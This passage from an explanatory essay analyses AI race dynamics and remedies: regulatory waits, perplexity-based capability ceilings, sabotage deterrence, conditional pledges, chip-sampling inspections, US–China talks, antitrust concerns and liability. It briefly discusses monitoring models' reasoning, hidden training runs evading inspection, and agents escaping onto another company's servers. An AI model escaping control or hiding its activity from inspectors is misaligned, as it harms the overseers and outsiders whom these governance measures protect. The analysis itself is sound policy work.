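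- Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
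- Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but leaves the levels to a qualified agency.

Under such a law, a company could test for longer without losing customers to domestic rivals, because they would have to wait too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter.

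The law would not bind developers in China, and American companies would lose more ground to them the more AI speeds up research. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 180 days and must wait 90 days before using it. If each model makes research 20% faster than the one before, the wait slows the company's progress by about 8%, or a month a year. A seven-month lead over a foreign rival that didn't wait would last about seven years. If each model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose three months a year, and the lead would last a little over two years. The wait would slow companies most when AI contributes most to its own development, which is when Amodei wants it. He would combine the law with tighter limits on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres.

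Companies might also comply with the law only on paper. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that is hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. The power to block a training run is harder to evade than a duty to write reports, but regulators would have to be willing to use it against some of the country's most valuable companies.

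Anthropic used to support state laws that mainly require companies to publish their safety practices. By June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* described transparency alone as no longer sufficient. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). But President Trump has declared that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

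### A ceiling for everyone

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and developers would pass each threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. Under these limits, a company that raced ahead would gain at most the time its rivals took to catch up, and a company that stopped to test would know how far ahead its rivals could get.

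The companies would need a common measure of capability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower scores are better. The last column of the table converts Pachocki's scores into a typical value of *p*, assuming natural logarithms.

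| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can monitor models better, for instance with a successor to the current practice of checking a model's written reasoning. But he has not named a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

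Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure, several of which Pachocki lists himself. Scores depend on the text used, and OpenAI measured these on its own internal code, which rivals can't use to test their models. Some text is impossible to predict, so scores will eventually flatten out at a level nobody knows. Near that level, a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability.

The measure also leaves out everything a developer does after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the company had taught its models to reason step by step. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. If companies had to stay above a certain perplexity, they would have a strong reason to focus on the later stages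 of training, where the limit would not apply.

Even so, perplexity may be a better basis for a limit than chip counts. thezvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from more efficient use of computing power. A limit on computing power would miss these gains, but perplexity would reflect the ones made in pretraining.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Amodei would have regulators enforce his limits, while OpenAI doesn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a penalty, each company in a prisoner's dilemma would still gain by secretly exceeding the cap.

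### Threats of sabotage

States have no common government to punish one that races, but they could punish each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, at first with spies and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The prospect of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying.

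In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that races against a restrained rival gets a payoff of 10 instead of 7. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, a 30% chance of the sabotage succeeding is enough to cancel the gain.

Critics doubt that states could know enough about a rival's project to carry out the threat at the right moment. States can photograph a data centre from space without learning how close its researchers are to a breakthrough, so they might attack too late or attack a harmless project. Progress may also come in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. And if a project's researchers and methods survive, sabotage might only delay it.

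Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war, so rivals may not believe the threat. If they do believe it, they have reason to hide their projects and spread them over many sites, which makes inspection harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise the danger of escalation and suggest that states make clear in advance what would provoke an attack and keep data centres away from cities. Their proposal also offers little help with defensive deployment, because no government would bomb a data centre to stop a model that finds software flaws unless it mistook the model for part of a bid for dominance.

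### Pledges that wait for others

An actor can avoid holding back alone by promising to hold back only if enough others make the same promise. A developer that is fairly sure each of its four rivals will hold back may still doubt that all four will, but it can sign a pledge that takes effect only once all five have signed. If one refuses, the developer loses nothing by having signed and carries on as before.

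If a pledge takes effect only once every participant has joined, any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, in part because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

Lowering the threshold removes each actor's veto but gives some actors a reason to stay out. If four of five developers are enough and they face a prisoner's dilemma, each would most like to be the one that keeps racing while the other four hold back. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took effect in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter.

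Someone also has to judge whether the others have kept their word once the pledge takes effect. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on rivals. But as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough to end the delay.

### When holding back is cheap

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research. In 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons. The convention has no inspection system.

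The United States had little to lose by giving up biological weapons. Its nuclear weapons could already deter a biological attack. Military planners considered biological weapons slow and unreliable because their effects depended on the weather and could spread to friendly troops. Scientific advisers also warned that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. T was therefore hardly better than R, and S was hardly worse than P, so the United States needed almost no confidence in Soviet restraint.

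The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, most of whom had nothing to do with the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violations only in 1992.

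Mistrust may have encouraged the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, US intelligence had fed the Soviet Union false reports of a secret American programme. Nixon's decision didn't persuade the Soviet Union to stop, but it was still reasonable, because the United States stayed safe and other countries gained a treaty against biological weapons.

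A bank waiting for a developer to test its flaw-finding model has no alternative protection. Faster patching and good backups would provide some, and so would giving vetted defenders early access to the model while everyone else waits. If a developer's customers have less to lose from the delay, the developer needs less confidence in its rivals to rationally hold back. Governments could take some of these measures without consulting any rival.

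### Small steps, announced in advance

The American psychologist Charles Osgood thought one side could reduce tension without disarming first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he advised a government to announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule whatever the other side said, and invite a response without demanding one. The government should keep enough weapons to defend itself throughout, and it could take a larger step if the other side responded.

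President Kennedy came close to testing this idea in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press published his speech in full, and Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

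The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this the "Kennedy experiment", but it had no control group. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders only eight months earlier, and both countries had finished large series of tests in 1962, so a halt required little sacrifice. Both countries continued testing underground. An earlier moratorium, begun in 1958, had ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Svenn Lindskold's 1978 review of laboratory studies broadly supported Osgood's advice, although players in a laboratory risk far less than governments do.

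OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores resembles one of Osgood's steps. The company released the figures despite their commercial sensitivity and hopes others will be equally open. Rivals could respond at little risk to themselves. A delayed training run is less suited to Osgood's method because rivals can't see it, whereas anyone with the right instruments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

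### Evaluators, an accord and inspections

OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Evaluators working inside several companies could provide that information. Amodei's plan would give them offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They could see safety procedures as well as test results. As the earlier calculation showed, learning that a rival is careful can ease the pressure to race.

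This only works if the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's report on Anthropic was unflattering, but a rival might reasonably prefer an evaluator that several companies chose together.

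Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Altman thinks talks about perplexity could help the companies keep their promise under the accord to develop common standards. Breaking that promise carries no penalty beyond embarrassment, so it may be enough in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

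Inspectors could also check how companies use their chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally record a trace of the model they are training. Each developer would declare its training runs, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the records on a random sample of chips.

Suppose a company secretly uses 2% of its chips for a forbidden run. Inspectors who check 100 chips have an 87% chance of finding at least one that took part. But in 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a run reaching the same performance would need only 0.25% of the chips, and inspectors checking 100 chips would have a 22% chance of catching it. They would have to check about 800 chips to get back to 87%.

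Inspectors can't sample chips in a data centre they don't know about, although satellites can spot the power plant that a large one needs. Records of computing also don't show how carefully a company tests its models, so they are better suited to enforcing a limit on training than to showing whether a rival is safe.

### Talks between the United States and China

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue by November. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, such a channel would let Washington explain before Beijing treated the break-in as an attack. This addresses the mistakes about a rival's actions that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe.

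A hotline's value depends on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call, as an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out. China would also have to believe the caller's explanation, which is hard if a deliberate attack would look the same.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI. This appears to go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

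VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the new agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments have not explained what counts as a major operation or how either would check the other's compliance. Until they do, a general who mistrusts the other side has little reason to change her plans.

Bessent also said the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's first essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That suspicion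 is understandable, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States denies it advanced chips.

Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but he also thinks Trump is freer to talk because he is confident in the American lead. This fits Jervis's view that a state can take more chances on cooperation when it could survive being cheated.

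### A safety agreement or a cartel

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise by several AI companies to delay new models could look like an illegal agreement to limit supply. In September, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let frontier companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller 2026, Law360). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Altman said that OpenAI could address safety without waiting for a waiver. Companies probably don't need one to share safety research, but they may need one to agree on release dates.

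The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel. Training frontier models costs a great deal, and the companies could spend less if none of them feared being overtaken by a more aggressive competitor. They could also bear new rules more easily than a small company could. During the Depression, the president of General Electric proposed government-backed trade associations that would have kept prices high. American railways once lobbied for public rates so that none of them could secretly offer customers a discount. In the magazine's view, Amodei's call to verify safety practices would serve a similar purpose.

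Members of a cartel and parties to a safety agreement both have to hold back when each could gain by breaking the agreement, and inspections help both arrangements last. A price cartel makes its customers worse off, whereas an agreement to test models for longer may protect customers, or may leave them without defensive tools while the companies save money. The companies' profit from slowing down therefore doesn't show whether the agreement is harmful, since competitors gain from ending any race that leaves them all worse off.

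A law would avoid the need for a waiver, because a company that obeys a regulation is not conspiring. But the law could still favour the companies that helped write it. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists promised changes, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state ones. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies to the critics that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public.

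Smaller companies would be safer from abuse if an agreement covered only testing and training, left prices and customers alone, and ended on a fixed date unless the government renewed it. Exempting companies below the frontier would also help, but only until they came close to competing with the leaders. Developers of open models would face a particular problem because they can't take back a model that a regulator later decides is dangerous.

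### Paying for harm to outsiders

Courts can already make companies pay for some of the harm their AI systems cause. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* argues for relying on this liability for now and requiring developers to publish their safety plans, without regulating development itself. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. He thinks a company that fails to take reasonable care should pay for the damage even if it has followed every rule.

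Liability works badly when victims can't identify who harmed them or afford to sue. It also fails for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1.7 trillion runs a 1% risk of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $17 billion. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a company would pay for some of the risk while it still had the money.

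A tax can discourage harm that no court could trace to one company. In 1992 Sweden began to charge large power and heating plants for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emitted. It returned the money to the plants in proportion to the energy they produced, so cleaner plants gained at the expense of dirtier ones. Emissions per unit of energy fell by about half over the next 15 years or so, although permits also contributed. A similar charge at Southaven would apply from a turbine's first day, however long it stayed. The risk that a model escapes would be harder to tax, because nobody can yet measure it the way a tax office can measure exhaust.

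Taxes work better when developers have already agreed to stop racing. In the earlier example of four developers, each unit of activity does 2.4 points of harm to outsiders. If the developers were racing, a tax of 2.4 per unit would reduce their activity from 8.6 to 6.2. That is about three times the best level of 2, because they would still be competing to get ahead. If they had already agreed to stop racing, the same tax would reduce their activity from 4.4 to 2.

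### Who each remedy protects

Some remedies make restraint rational mainly by giving the racers what they want, while others also give them a reason to avoid harming people outside the race.

| Remedy | What racers gain | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage | Less fear of a rival's sudden victory | Possibly less risk of a superintelligence disaster, but more risk of war |
| Pledges and ceilings set by the companies | An end to a race they did not want | Protection from disasters the companies also fear |
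| An incident hotline | Fewer false alarms | Less risk of a war started by mistake |
| Mandatory tests and the power to block models | Assurance that rivals face the same rules | Protection from the dangers that regulators test for |
| Faster patching and backups | Less to lose by holding back | Safer software, whoever is ahead |
| Liability and taxes | Little, since they pay more | Less harm and, if they win in court, compensation |

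Mandatory tests protect outsiders only from dangers on the regulator's list. Amodei's list covers biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. A model could pass tests for all of these even if the turbines that powered its training had polluted the air in south Memphis. An American agency also has little reason to count harm to people in other countries.

Embedded evaluators could help either group, depending on who reads their reports. A confidential report might reassure a rival developer that the tests were under control. Before escaping agents reached its servers, a company such as Hugging Face would need to know that the escape had started.
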